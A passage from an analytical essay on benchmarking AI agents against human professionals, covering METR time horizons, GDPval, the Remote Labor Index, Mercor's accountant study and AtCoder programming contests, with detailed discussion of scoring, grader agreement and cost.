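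METR also changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved. Failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve slope gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve could stay high for longer and then drop steeply, which almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

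The human times are uncertain as well. METR calculates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its estimates within a factor of four. The tasks rated longest probably rank so high partly because their times were overestimated. METR's rough correction for this would lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

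For these reasons, the exact time horizon of a 2026 model is a poor basis for a decision. The long-run trend is better supported because most errors in the tasks shift all models' horizons in the same direction.

### What it costs to time experts

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but each one needs people to do it. Two attempts at each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would come to:

2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 expert hours

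The more than 800 attempts in METR's original study took 2,529 hours in total, so this extension alone would take more working time than the whole study. At METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, it would cost $160,000. But the few people who can complete a 32-hour research task charge more, so the cost could easily exceed a million dollars.

The 3,200-hour estimate also assumes that every attempt succeeds. If experts failed as often as in the original study, METR would need about four attempts per task to time two successful ones, and the total could approach 6,200 hours. Some people would give up early, which would reduce the total, but experts may also fail more often on longer tasks.

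METR's figures on noise suggest that with two successful attempts per task, about 80% of the measured times would be within a factor of two of the true length. An informed guess is usually within a factor of four and costs almost nothing. Measured times are clearly better, but a tester with a limited budget might get a more accurate horizon by writing more tasks and estimating their lengths.

The speed of progress is another constraint. If horizons double every 131 days and agents can do 16-hour tasks when METR starts recruiting, new agents will be able to do 32-hour tasks about four months later. MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks that METR made with Epoch AI, seems to have become partly saturated while they were still developing it.

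### METR's November 2026 update

METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the main result, which is that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

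METR went beyond the old limit of 16 hours by adding tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's coverage, explains that METR also added open-ended tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

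Experts have a larger role in these tasks than in the time horizon, because people judge the agents' work or do the same work themselves. The philosophy task includes a direct comparison with people. The result on evaluation design would be easier to interpret alongside the share of METR staff's own proposals that their colleagues find useful, since most first ideas for an evaluation may be poor, whether they come from agents or people.

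The difference between checkable work and judgment matters because developers can use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks where a program can verify the answer. A suite scored by programs therefore tests agents on the kind of work that is easiest to train them for. Sayash Kapoor, who helped build CORE-Bench, welcomed METR's more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

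Data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI suggest an even larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with extrapolations of METR's trend. For September 2026, Naam's extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work, which implies a horizon of about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which implies about nine minutes.

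This is strong evidence against reading a horizon as the length of job one can hand over to an agent, but weaker evidence that METR's measurements are wrong. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, so the figure is not a METR measurement. The companies' employees also know their own code. If the internal figures count these employees' hours, we would expect a gap of five to 18 times from that alone, based on METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers. Some internal tasks may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam addresses.

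### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

Anthropic ran out of usable tests for Claude Opus 4.6 and relied largely on a survey of 16 of its researchers. It concluded that the model could not do the whole job of a junior researcher, which is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

A survey has advantages here. The 16 respondents had used the model in their daily work, which includes the unclear goals and long projects that tests leave out, and they knew what an entry-level colleague does. A survey also takes a few hours of staff time instead of thousands, so a company can repeat it for every release.

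But nobody compared the model's work with that of an entry-level researcher. The survey measured only what people believed the comparison would show, and METR's first trial with programmers had shown how far people can misjudge the effect of AI on their own work. The developer's employees also have an interest in the answer, since a yes could have delayed the release or led to stricter safeguards. Even if all 16 answered honestly, outsiders have good reason to want other evidence.

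METR's objections, described earlier, concerned how Anthropic asked its question. The lowest option covered everything below 50%, so a researcher who put the probability at 2% had to give the same answer as one who put it at 45%, although the difference is crucial for a safety decision. Anthropic also followed up with only the five people who had given worrying answers, which could only make the final result more reassuring. Some of the five may really have misunderstood the question, but other respondents may have misunderstood it in the opposite direction, and Anthropic could not discover that without questioning them too.

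Since then, Anthropic has let METR examine its internal evidence. Unlike the survey, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to Newsroom America, METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. AI can speed up research without replacing any particular employee, and such a speedup is closer to what the safety policy is meant to guard against, which is AI development becoming much faster than people can supervise.

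An outside assessor removes much of the conflict of interest, but readers can check very little of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and say where they depended on removed material. It also reports that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

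Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and points out that OpenAI has published far more detailed data about its own work. Even if Anthropic's concern about helping competitors is sincere, the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment of evidence that even METR found hard to interpret.

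## GDPval and the Remote Labor Index: professional work judged side by side

METR's time horizon reflects how long experts take to do a task, but not how good their work is. Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 have people compare an AI model's work with a professional's on the same task. They are OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety built with Scale AI. By February 2026, the top score was 74% on GDPval but only 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Newer models have since reached 84.9% and 15.8%, respectively.

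### GDPval: tasks from 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, ranging from software developers to social workers and film editors. They come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. In each sector, GDPval includes the mostly digital occupations whose workers earn the most in total.

Professionals from these occupations wrote 30 tasks per occupation, or 1,320 in all. They had 14 years of experience on average, and fewer than one in ten applicants passed the selection. Each task consists of a request, usually with files to work from, and the finished product the professional made for it. At least three reviewers checked every task.

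The paper gives the average working time as seven hours, but its summary tables list 8.6 hours for the full set and 9.5 for the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published. A few very long tasks raise these averages, and half of the published tasks take five hours or less.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) summarizes a typical task, in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. The model gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices. It has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web and deliver the quote as an Excel file.

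### Nine verdicts per task

For the 220 published tasks, OpenAI compared each model with the professionals as follows:

1. The model attempted every task three times.
2. An expert from the same occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, including the professional's.
3. The expert ranked the pieces and explained the ranking in writing. This took more than an hour on average.
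4. Three experts judged each attempt, which made nine comparisons per task.

That comes to 220 × 9 = 1,980 comparisons, or about 2,000 hours of expert time for each model, nearly as much as the total for METR's original time-horizon study.

The experts often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict as 1 if the expert prefers the AI's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the expert prefers the professional's. They then measure how well two verdicts on the same piece of work agree:

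agreement = 1 − |first verdict − second verdict|

Agreement between experts averaged 71% across all the models. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a tie counts as half agreement with a win or a loss, and two verdicts often match by chance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 study, won 34.1% of its comparisons, tied 13.5% and lost 52.4%. Experts giving verdicts at random in those proportions would score 53% on this measure. Agreement was also lower for the stronger models, because their work was harder to tell from a professional's.

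One expert's verdict on a single file is weak evidence of its quality. When OpenAI asked other experts to re-judge comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of cases. OpenAI did not do the same for GPT-5's wins, some of which would presumably have been reversed too. An average over almost 2,000 verdicts is much more reliable, provided that the experts' errors don't consistently favor one side.

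OpenAI also trained an automatic grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The experts agreed with one another only five points more often, but chance alone would produce agreement more than 50% of the time. The grader is built on GPT-5 and did worst when grading capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own output. OpenAI does not consider it a full substitute for experts.

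### What to do with ties

Opus 4.1 won 34.1% of its comparisons with the professionals. OpenAI's headline figure also counts ties as successes, which raises the score to 47.6% and makes it sound close to parity. The table adds two other common ways of scoring, along with Brand and Burnham's results for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The last two columns are calculated from the wins and ties.

| Model | Wins | Ties | Wins and ties | Ties count half | Ties left out |
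|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 34.1% | 13.5% | 47.6% | 40.9% | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.2 (highest effort) | 50% | 21% | 71% | 60.5% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60% | 14% | 74% | 67% | 70% |

Whether ties count as successes also affects the gap between models. GPT-5.2 Pro leads the other version of GPT-5.2 by three points if they do and by ten if they don't.

Counting ties as successes also raises the score that represents parity above 50%. If a model's work were exactly as good as the professionals' and 13.5% of comparisons ended in a tie, each side would win 43.25%, and the model would score about 57% in wins and ties. With half credit for ties, parity is always 50%.

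Brand and Burnham prefer to count wins and ties together, because some tasks, such as answering a simple enquiry about a pension plan, leave little room to improve on the professional's version. That is a good reason to treat a tie as adequate work, but not as evidence that the model is better. The clearest solution is to publish wins, ties and losses separately.

OpenAI has not always done so. The comparison table in *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives only the combined figure: 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 82.3% for GPT-5.5 Pro and 82.0% for GPT-5.4 Pro. With 220 tasks, chance can move a score by about two points, so these four models can't be ranked. Patwardhan and colleagues argued that a win rate has no upper limit, since evaluators can replace the human work with work from ever stronger models. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs GDPval tasks in roughly this way, using an AI judge to compare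 models with one another. This leaves room for stronger models to score higher, but it no longer compares them with professionals.

### The Remote Labor Index: work that a client paid for

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected finished projects instead of commissioning tasks. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for a sample of past work. Each sample included the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. After removing unsuitable projects and adding some from other sources, they had 240. The professionals reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on a project, with a median of 11.5. The average price was $633.

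In one project, a client wants the rectangular stone in an engagement ring design replaced with a marquise-cut one, which is pointed at both ends. The designer gets a photograph and a table of specifications, and must deliver a 3D model of the new ring and realistic pictures of it in rose gold and yellow gold.

Evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and choose one of three verdicts:

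1. The AI's work meets the brief less well than the freelancer's or is of significantly lower quality, so that a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It meets the brief as well as the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It also exceeds the freelancer's work in overall quality.

The automation rate is the share of projects that receive the second or third verdict from a majority of three evaluators. If the freelancer's work has a small flaw, evaluators are supposed to forgive a similar flaw in the AI's.

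When the Remote Labor Index was released in October 2025, the general-purpose agent Manus scored highest, completing six of 240 projects (2.5%). The weakest of the six agents completed two. Scores near zero distinguish agents as poorly as scores near 100%, so Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare pairs of AI deliverables directly. Newer models generally did better than older ones, even when neither deliverable would have satisfied the client.

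When almost every project fails, evaluators will agree often even by chance. The evaluators here agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. The comparisons between two AI deliverables are better evidence of consistency. Evaluators agreed on 57% of these, where chance agreement is 33%, and gave opposite verdicts on only 6%.

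Mazeika and colleagues also rechecked every success, and checked a random 50 projects for successes wrongly marked as failures. They found none, but the rate of such errors could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. Correcting errors at that rate would more than triple Manus's score, to about 8%, which is still very low.

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5's first published score was 16.1%, on 218 projects. US export controls had interrupted the testing, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%, still well ahead of the other two models. The leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no confidence intervals.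 Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are only five projects apart, too few to rank them, but Fable 5's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

Better models account for only part of the rise since 2025. In some set-ups, the first agents had one hour per project. Agents tested in July had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use.

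The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, adjusted to match human verdicts on older AI models. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human evaluators passed, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's. These projects can be difficult to judge. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture from an image generator alongside a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it to notice the mismatch.

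### Why GPT-5.5 scores 85% on one and 6% on the other

GPT-5.5 took both tests, so the choice of model can't explain the gap. The table sets out the other differences.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 public | 240, of which 10 public |
| Origin | Professionals wrote them from their own work | Finished projects, mostly by freelancers |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
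| Median human time | 5 hours (public tasks) | 11.5 hours |
| Typical product | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, drawings |
| Can graders see which work is human? | Not from the labels | Yes |
| Average time per verdict | More than an hour | 11.4 minutes |
| Success | Experts prefer the AI's work or call a tie | A reasonable client would accept it in place of the freelancer's |
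| Best score in the original paper | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| Latest score cited here | 84.9% (April 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

The evidence for task length as the explanation is weak. On GDPval, models did best on tasks under two hours and worse as tasks got longer. On the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't fall as the time the freelancer needed increases. Agents fail at some quick jobs, such as writing down music by ear, but finish others in minutes that take a person many hours. A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, also provides evidence against length. Its tasks in banking, consulting and law take experts about two hours, yet the best score in February 2026 was only 30%. However, APEX-Agents uses a different scoring method, and its designers deliberately made the tasks harder for models.

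The kind of work probably matters most. GDPval consists largely of research and writing. A model can produce the equipment quote by writing code to fill in a spreadsheet, then check the numbers by reading them as text. To check the ring, it has to rotate a 3D object and see whether the small metal claws holding the stone look right. Fable 5's ring was far better than those of earlier models, but its claws were crudely rounded, and the Center for AI Safety judged that a client would not accept it.

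The selection of projects widened this difference. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of the projects. They reasonably wanted a test with room for progress, but this means the 15.8% doesn't estimate how agents would score on freelance work as a whole. The projects that agents completed in 2025 included reports, data visualizations, logos and sound editing, so an index with more writing would have given a higher score.

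The tools may also have limited the agents' performance. Brand and Burnham point out that programs such as Photoshop don't run on the Linux desktops the agents used, and that agents in one early set-up depended on a separate video generator that garbled text. Both problems affect design work much more than spreadsheet work.

The amount of instruction explains less. Both benchmarks supply everything the worker needs, and experts rated 89% of GDPval's published tasks as well specified. But GPT-5 did worse in a separate trial in which Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. It did worse mainly because it struggled to work out the context, which agrees with the results on ambiguous requests described earlier. The trial tested only GPT-5, so it doesn't show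 how much the same cuts would have hurt a professional's work.

More instruction would also help only a little with the ring. A brief can list the stone's dimensions, but it can't easily describe what makes a ring look well made. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project but dropped them because work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

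Work succeeds on the Remote Labor Index if a reasonable client would accept it, while on GDPval experts choose between an AI's file and a professional's. A poor AI file can therefore win on GDPval because the professional's is worse, but a usable one can also lose because the professional's is slightly better. When experts reviewed GPT-5's losses on GDPval, they rated only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, roughly 18% of its files were unfit for use, and the other 82% would have been acceptable, assuming its winning files were. GPT-5 scored 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, so judging GDPval by whether the work was acceptable would have made the gap between the two benchmarks larger.

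The threshold may still hurt agents on projects with many parts. A client who needs the 3D model to manufacture the ring can't use the pictures alone. If a project needs ten separate elements and an agent gets each right 80% of the time, all ten are right in only 0.8^10, or about 11%, of projects.

Neither benchmark includes results for a second professional doing the same tasks. On GDPval, the professional who wrote each request also made the file that the model's work is compared with, and so knew exactly what the request meant. Another expert might win less than half of the comparisons with that file. Another freelancer would also fail some of the Remote Labor Index projects. If clients accepted 70% of a second freelancer's work, about the rate at which maintainers accepted human fixes in METR's review, Fable 5's score of 15.8% would be 23% of the human level.

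### What blind grading cannot hide

OpenAI removed model names from GDPval's files, but experts may still have recognized the models by their style. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. An expert who suspects a file comes from an AI may look harder for mistakes, or may be impressed that a machine could produce it. OpenAI could measure the effect by asking experts to guess which file was the AI's, then comparing the verdicts of those who guessed right with the verdicts of the rest.

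On the Remote Labor Index, evaluators know which work is the freelancer's, so any such bias could be stronger. It can't have mattered much in 2025, when agents delivered eight-second videos instead of eight-minute ones, but it matters more as the agents' work improves and verdicts become closer.

Formatting can also sway graders, who see the layout even when they don't know who did the work. Opus 4.1 came first overall and stood out for appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) suggests that graders favor neat formatting even when the content is no better, since models did considerably worse against professionals on plain text. That comparison is imperfect because the plain-text tasks come from different occupations than the other tasks.

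OpenAI's prompting experiment gives more direct evidence. GPT-5 left black squares in more than half of its PDF files. OpenAI then prompted it to convert its work to images, inspect them and fix any problems, along with other checks. The black squares disappeared, the share of slide decks with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. Most of the prompt concerned presentation, so better presentation probably accounts for much of the gain.

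Clients also care about presentation, and black squares in a quote are a real defect. But an expert who doesn't check the prices may prefer a polished file with a wrong price to a plain one with the right price. Asking experts to judge accuracy and presentation separately would show how often this happens.

### Clients, revisions and the cost of checking

Both benchmarks give the model one request and grade one delivery. A jeweller would normally show the client a draft and change the claws if the client said they looked heavy. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that depends on talking to clients, such as tutoring, and tells agents not to ask questions. GDPval leaves out tasks that rely on conversation, a firm's own software or knowledge that nobody has written down. Agents therefore can't correct a misunderstanding, but they also don't have to find out what the client wants. Brand and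 Burnham conclude that even top scores on such benchmarks would mean that professionals delegate and check more work, and would not show that AI can replace them.

Checking takes long enough to change what a win rate is worth. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time an expert would need to try the model once, review the result and redo the task if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × expert's own time

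On the published tasks, an expert needs 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's version. GPT-5 takes about four and a half minutes, so it is 90 times as fast as the expert. But its win rate is 39%, so an expert who reviews GPT-5's version and redoes the work in the other 61% of cases would need an expected 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 minutes, or about 360. That is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI.

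If the model's speed and the review time stayed the same, GPT-5.5's 84.9% would raise this to 2.3 times. A model that never failed would raise it only to 3.6 times, because the expert would still have to review everything. These figures come from calculations, not a trial of uplift. They ignore the time an expert would save by repairing a flawed file instead of starting again, and the harm from serious mistakes the expert misses. Experts judged that about 3% of GPT-5's losing files would be catastrophic if used, for example because they contained a wrong diagnosis.

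### Agents' Last Exam: professional tasks scored by code

Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), led from the University of California, Berkeley, also uses projects that professionals had already completed, but a program grades the agent's work. The program compares the agent's files with the expert's or checks them against fixed criteria. More than 250 experts contributed to the 1,490 tasks, which cover 55 fields.

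Grading with code costs little and produces the same result every time, and an attractive layout doesn't affect the score. It also limits which tasks the benchmark can include. Sun and colleagues would reject a request to design a role-playing game with monsters, because no program can determine whether the game is good. They would accept a request to rebuild an existing game in a particular tool, because a program can compare the maps and characters with the original. The ring would qualify only if the client had specified every measurement, leaving the designer nothing to decide. The criteria can also be too narrow or too lenient, as with SWE-bench's hidden tests, so experts review them before a task is added. Only 150 tasks are public, to limit contamination.

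PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported in July that the best set-up, GPT-5.5 in Codex, fully completed 26.2% of the tasks and 8.6% of the hardest group. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code completed none of the hardest tasks. GPT-5.5's 26.2% lies between its 84.9% on GDPval and its 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, although all three sets of tasks consist of professional work.

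By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed scores of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 55.5% for Claude Opus 5 on Agents' Last Exam. Tasks can receive partial scores, and OpenAI doesn't state whether its figures are average scores or the share of tasks fully completed. If they are averages, agents have improved by less than the rise from 26.2% suggests.

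## Accountants and contest programmers: how the choice of expert changes the result

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index compare a model's work on each task with one professional's. If a dozen people do the same task, their scores can range from zero to nearly full marks, so an agent that beats some of them may lose to others. A study of junior accountants and a series of contests for elite programmers tested AI against people at opposite ends of the skill range.

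### Twelve accountants and four month-end tasks

Mercor, the company behind the APEX-Agents benchmark, hires professionals to create tests and data for AI developers. According to Mercor (2026), more than 40 accountants with a median of 11 years' experience wrote its APEX-Accounting benchmark. Each task is set in a fictional company at the end of a month, with its own accounts, business records and accounting software. An AI judge checks the work against an average of 13.7 criteria per task and agrees with expert graders 97% of the time.

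*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that Mercor then hired 12 accountants to do simplified versions of four tasks without AI. Barton calls them junior, although all were licensed and had about five and a half years' experience on average. They had to search a company's files for the right numbers, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

The accountants scored 37% on average. Their accuracy ranged from 0% to about 90%, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes.

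Opus 5 cost $0.21 for each criterion it met. At the median US accountant's wage, the accountants cost $10.35 per criterion met, 49 times as much. Part of that gap comes from the accountants' low scores. If they had met every criterion in the same time, they would still have cost about 18 times as much per criterion as the model. Neither comparison includes the cost of checking the work.

The scores are low partly because Mercor originally designed the tasks to make models fail. The files contain realistic but hard-to-spot requirements, and later figures depend on earlier ones. Suppose eight of a task's 12 criteria depend on the total of unpaid bills. An accountant who overlooks one bill and does everything else correctly gets 4 out of 12, or 33%. An average of 37% therefore doesn't mean the accountants got most of the work wrong. The people who wrote the tasks had predicted about 30% for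 a junior accountant and 55% for a mid-level one. One of them said "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results".

Simplifying the tasks limited what the study could measure. Some benchmark tasks now take teams of experts tens of hours to build, and one person would need similar time and help to complete them. The simpler versions gave individual accountants a fair chance, but they were too easy for the best models. Mercor had planned to measure uplift but had to drop the idea, because a person can't improve on a model that scores 100% alone. For the same reason, the study can't show how far ahead of the accountants Opus 5 is, or whether it is better than other recent models that scored at or near 100%.

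The set-up also left out much of an accountant's job. The participants had no colleagues to ask and no knowledge of the company from earlier months, which made the tasks harder for them than similar work in an office. But they didn't have to deal with clients or work out what to ask, and people may be better than the model at both. Barton limits the conclusion to medium-length, well-defined tasks and doesn't argue that AI can replace accountants. Even for such tasks, 20 attempts at four tasks are weaker evidence than single attempts at 20 different tasks. Mercor built the benchmark, recruited the accountants and published the comparison.

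### Programmers against the same clock

AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, supplied the problems for ALE-Bench, the optimization benchmark described earlier. In AtCoder's heuristic contests, entrants write programs for problems such as planning deliveries or factory production. Nobody knows the best possible score, so a program can nearly always be improved.

In the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals, 12 of the world's best heuristic programmers competed for ten hours against a model from OpenAI. The model led for most of the contest, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak (Psyho) overtook it at the end. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reports a margin of about 9.5%. The model had no human help and followed the same rules as the people, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics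 World Finals*.

Psyho announced that humanity had prevailed. It would have been equally accurate to announce that AI had beaten 11 of 12 elite programmers.

An AI agent first won a live heuristic contest that December, when Sakana AI's ALE-Agent finished ahead of 804 people in a four-hour online contest. The problem was to plan investments in machines that produce apples, in machines that build those machines, and so on. ALE-Agent called its two underlying models 4,773 times, about once every three seconds, at a total cost of around $1,300. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be difficult for AI because it requires insight from experiments. Nochide still thought people had been better at gaining such insight, and attributed the win to a huge amount of trial and error combined with reasoning.

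One win can exaggerate an agent's ability. ALE-Agent's results over all its contests gave it a rating equivalent to 66th place among active entrants. A rating is better evidence of general skill because it combines results from many problems, including some that suit the agent less well.

Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system easily won the heuristic contest at the July 2026 finals. The contest now lasted two days, and the organizers had chosen a problem they hoped would favour people. Psyho guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the system's score.

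OpenAI's system also entered the finals' other division, where problems have exact solutions. It solved all five problems in seven hours, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. Another AI system outscored the top contestant at that year's International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, by 535.4 to 498.27 out of 600 under the contestants' time and submission limits (Ginsburg, 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*).

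### What a live contest controls

A live contest uses new problems, so no entrant can have memorized the answers. The finalists also have a financial incentive to try hard. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) lists a first prize of 1 million yen and another 600,000 yen if the winner also beats the AI. The professionals in the ARTEMIS study received a flat fee, so they had no such incentive.

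The rules are public too. Entrants have to wait five minutes between submissions, and only the last valid one counts. AtCoder then runs that submission on inputs it didn't use for the provisional ranking, so a lucky early score doesn't decide the result.

OpenAI sponsored both finals, but the organizers set the problems and a program calculated the scores, so OpenAI had less influence over the comparison than Mercor had over its own. But outsiders can't repeat the 2025 result, because OpenAI didn't identify the model.

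These contests test a narrow kind of work. The problem statement defines the goal exactly, nobody has to maintain the code afterwards, and a program can measure success. Giving agents and people the same amount of time, as METR does, also favours an agent that can try far more programs than a person can.

AtCoder's *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* warns that generating many programs and selecting among them could let computing power decide its ordinary short contests. *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) bars generative AI from short heuristic contests from 29 August 2026, except for code completion.

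For longer contests, AtCoder is considering separate divisions for people with and without AI. Its survey of entrants, *長期AHCの参加部門に関するアンケート*, explains that people with expensive AI subscriptions already have less and less to work out themselves. AI-free divisions would also help evaluators, who could otherwise lose one of the few large groups of motivated experts still working without AI. METR has already had trouble finding programmers willing to work without it.

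### What "beats experts" can mean

The accountancy study and the 2025 programming final each involved 12 people, but beating the best of them means something very different in each. The table shows how the choice of comparison group affects when AI counts as having beaten people.

| Comparison group | AI system that fell short | AI system that came out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 junior accountants (37%) | GPT-4o, near 0% | OpenAI's o3, spring 2025 |
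| Best accuracy among those accountants (about 90%) | GPT-5, about 69% | Claude Opus 5, 100% |
| Everyone in a large online programming contest | ALE-Agent, May 2025 (21st, against about 1,000 people) | ALE-Agent, December 2025 (first, against 804 people) |
| World champion in heuristic programming | OpenAI's model, 2025 | OpenAI's system, July 2026 |

On Mercor's tasks, GPT-5 did nearly twice as well as the average accountant but worse than the best. Whether GPT-5 could be said to beat accountants therefore depended on which accountants it was compared with.

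The number of people matters as well as their skill. Suppose an agent always performs at the same level and would beat 90% of a profession. It has a 90% chance of beating one randomly chosen member. To beat the best of 12, it has to beat all of them, which has a probability of:

0.9^12 = 28%

To have an even chance of beating the best of 12 people chosen at random from the profession, the agent would have to be better than about 94% of its members. Against the best of 804, it would have to be better than 99.9%. A world final is harder still, because its entrants have already beaten many others to qualify.

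The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used published human scores on technical and scientific benchmarks to try to place people of different skill levels on the same scale as AI models. An average person scored 0.55, a specialist in the field 2.54, a committee of specialists 2.97 and a top performer 4.53. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81. On this scale, the top performer is as far above the specialist as the specialist is above the average person.

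The numbers are rough, since most groups have only two to four data points. The "top performer" level, for example, is based partly on one mathematics olympiad medallist's score of 90% on a set of contest problems. When the researchers included common-sense tests, the average person ranked above the specialists, because people in the "average" group had mostly taken tests that are easy for humans and hard for AI. The scale is useful for showing that "expert level" covers a wide range, but not for determining when AI reaches a particular point in that range.

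### When the agent wins every time

A comparison with people can saturate just as a benchmark can. If one agent beats the experts in 99% of contests and another in 99.9%, the first has a 37% chance of winning 100 contests in a row and the second a 90% chance, so both could easily finish with a perfect record.

A score with no maximum postpones saturation because the agent's lead over people can keep growing. Scores capped at the level of a median human don't show gains beyond that level. In the exact-solution division of the 2026 finals, OpenAI's system got full marks, so a better system could have improved only on speed. A lead in points is hard to interpret, though. Extra time is easier to understand, as in Psyho's guess that matching the agent would take a few more days, and evaluators could measure it by letting people continue until they match the agent.

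Evaluators could also recruit stronger people, but only up to the level of a world champion. Teams can do better than individuals if their members succeed on different tasks, but the gain may be small. In XBOW's experiment, five testers together captured only 2.5 percentage points more of the flags than the best tester did alone.

Evaluators could also compare the agent with people who use AI. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* described language models in June 2026 as useful but deeply flawed assistants for mathematicians. A person who catches an assistant's mistakes may do better than either would alone. Akiba (2025) describes how a human team won that year's ICFP programming contest after an AI system improved the code they had written by hand. Evaluators would also have to test the same AI alone to find out what the people contribute. On Mercor's tasks,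 accountants using Opus 5 could at best have tied with it.

Longer tasks cost more, but they give people more time to learn from their mistakes, which helped engineers against the agents of 2024. The 2026 programming final was longer than the previous year's, yet people lost by a wider margin, probably because the newer AI system made more difference than the extra time.

### First Proof and problems nobody has solved

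The remaining option is to use problems at the edge of what people can do. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, comes close to this. It collects problems from its contributors' own research that they have solved but not published. Each problem therefore has a solution that AI models can't have seen in training.

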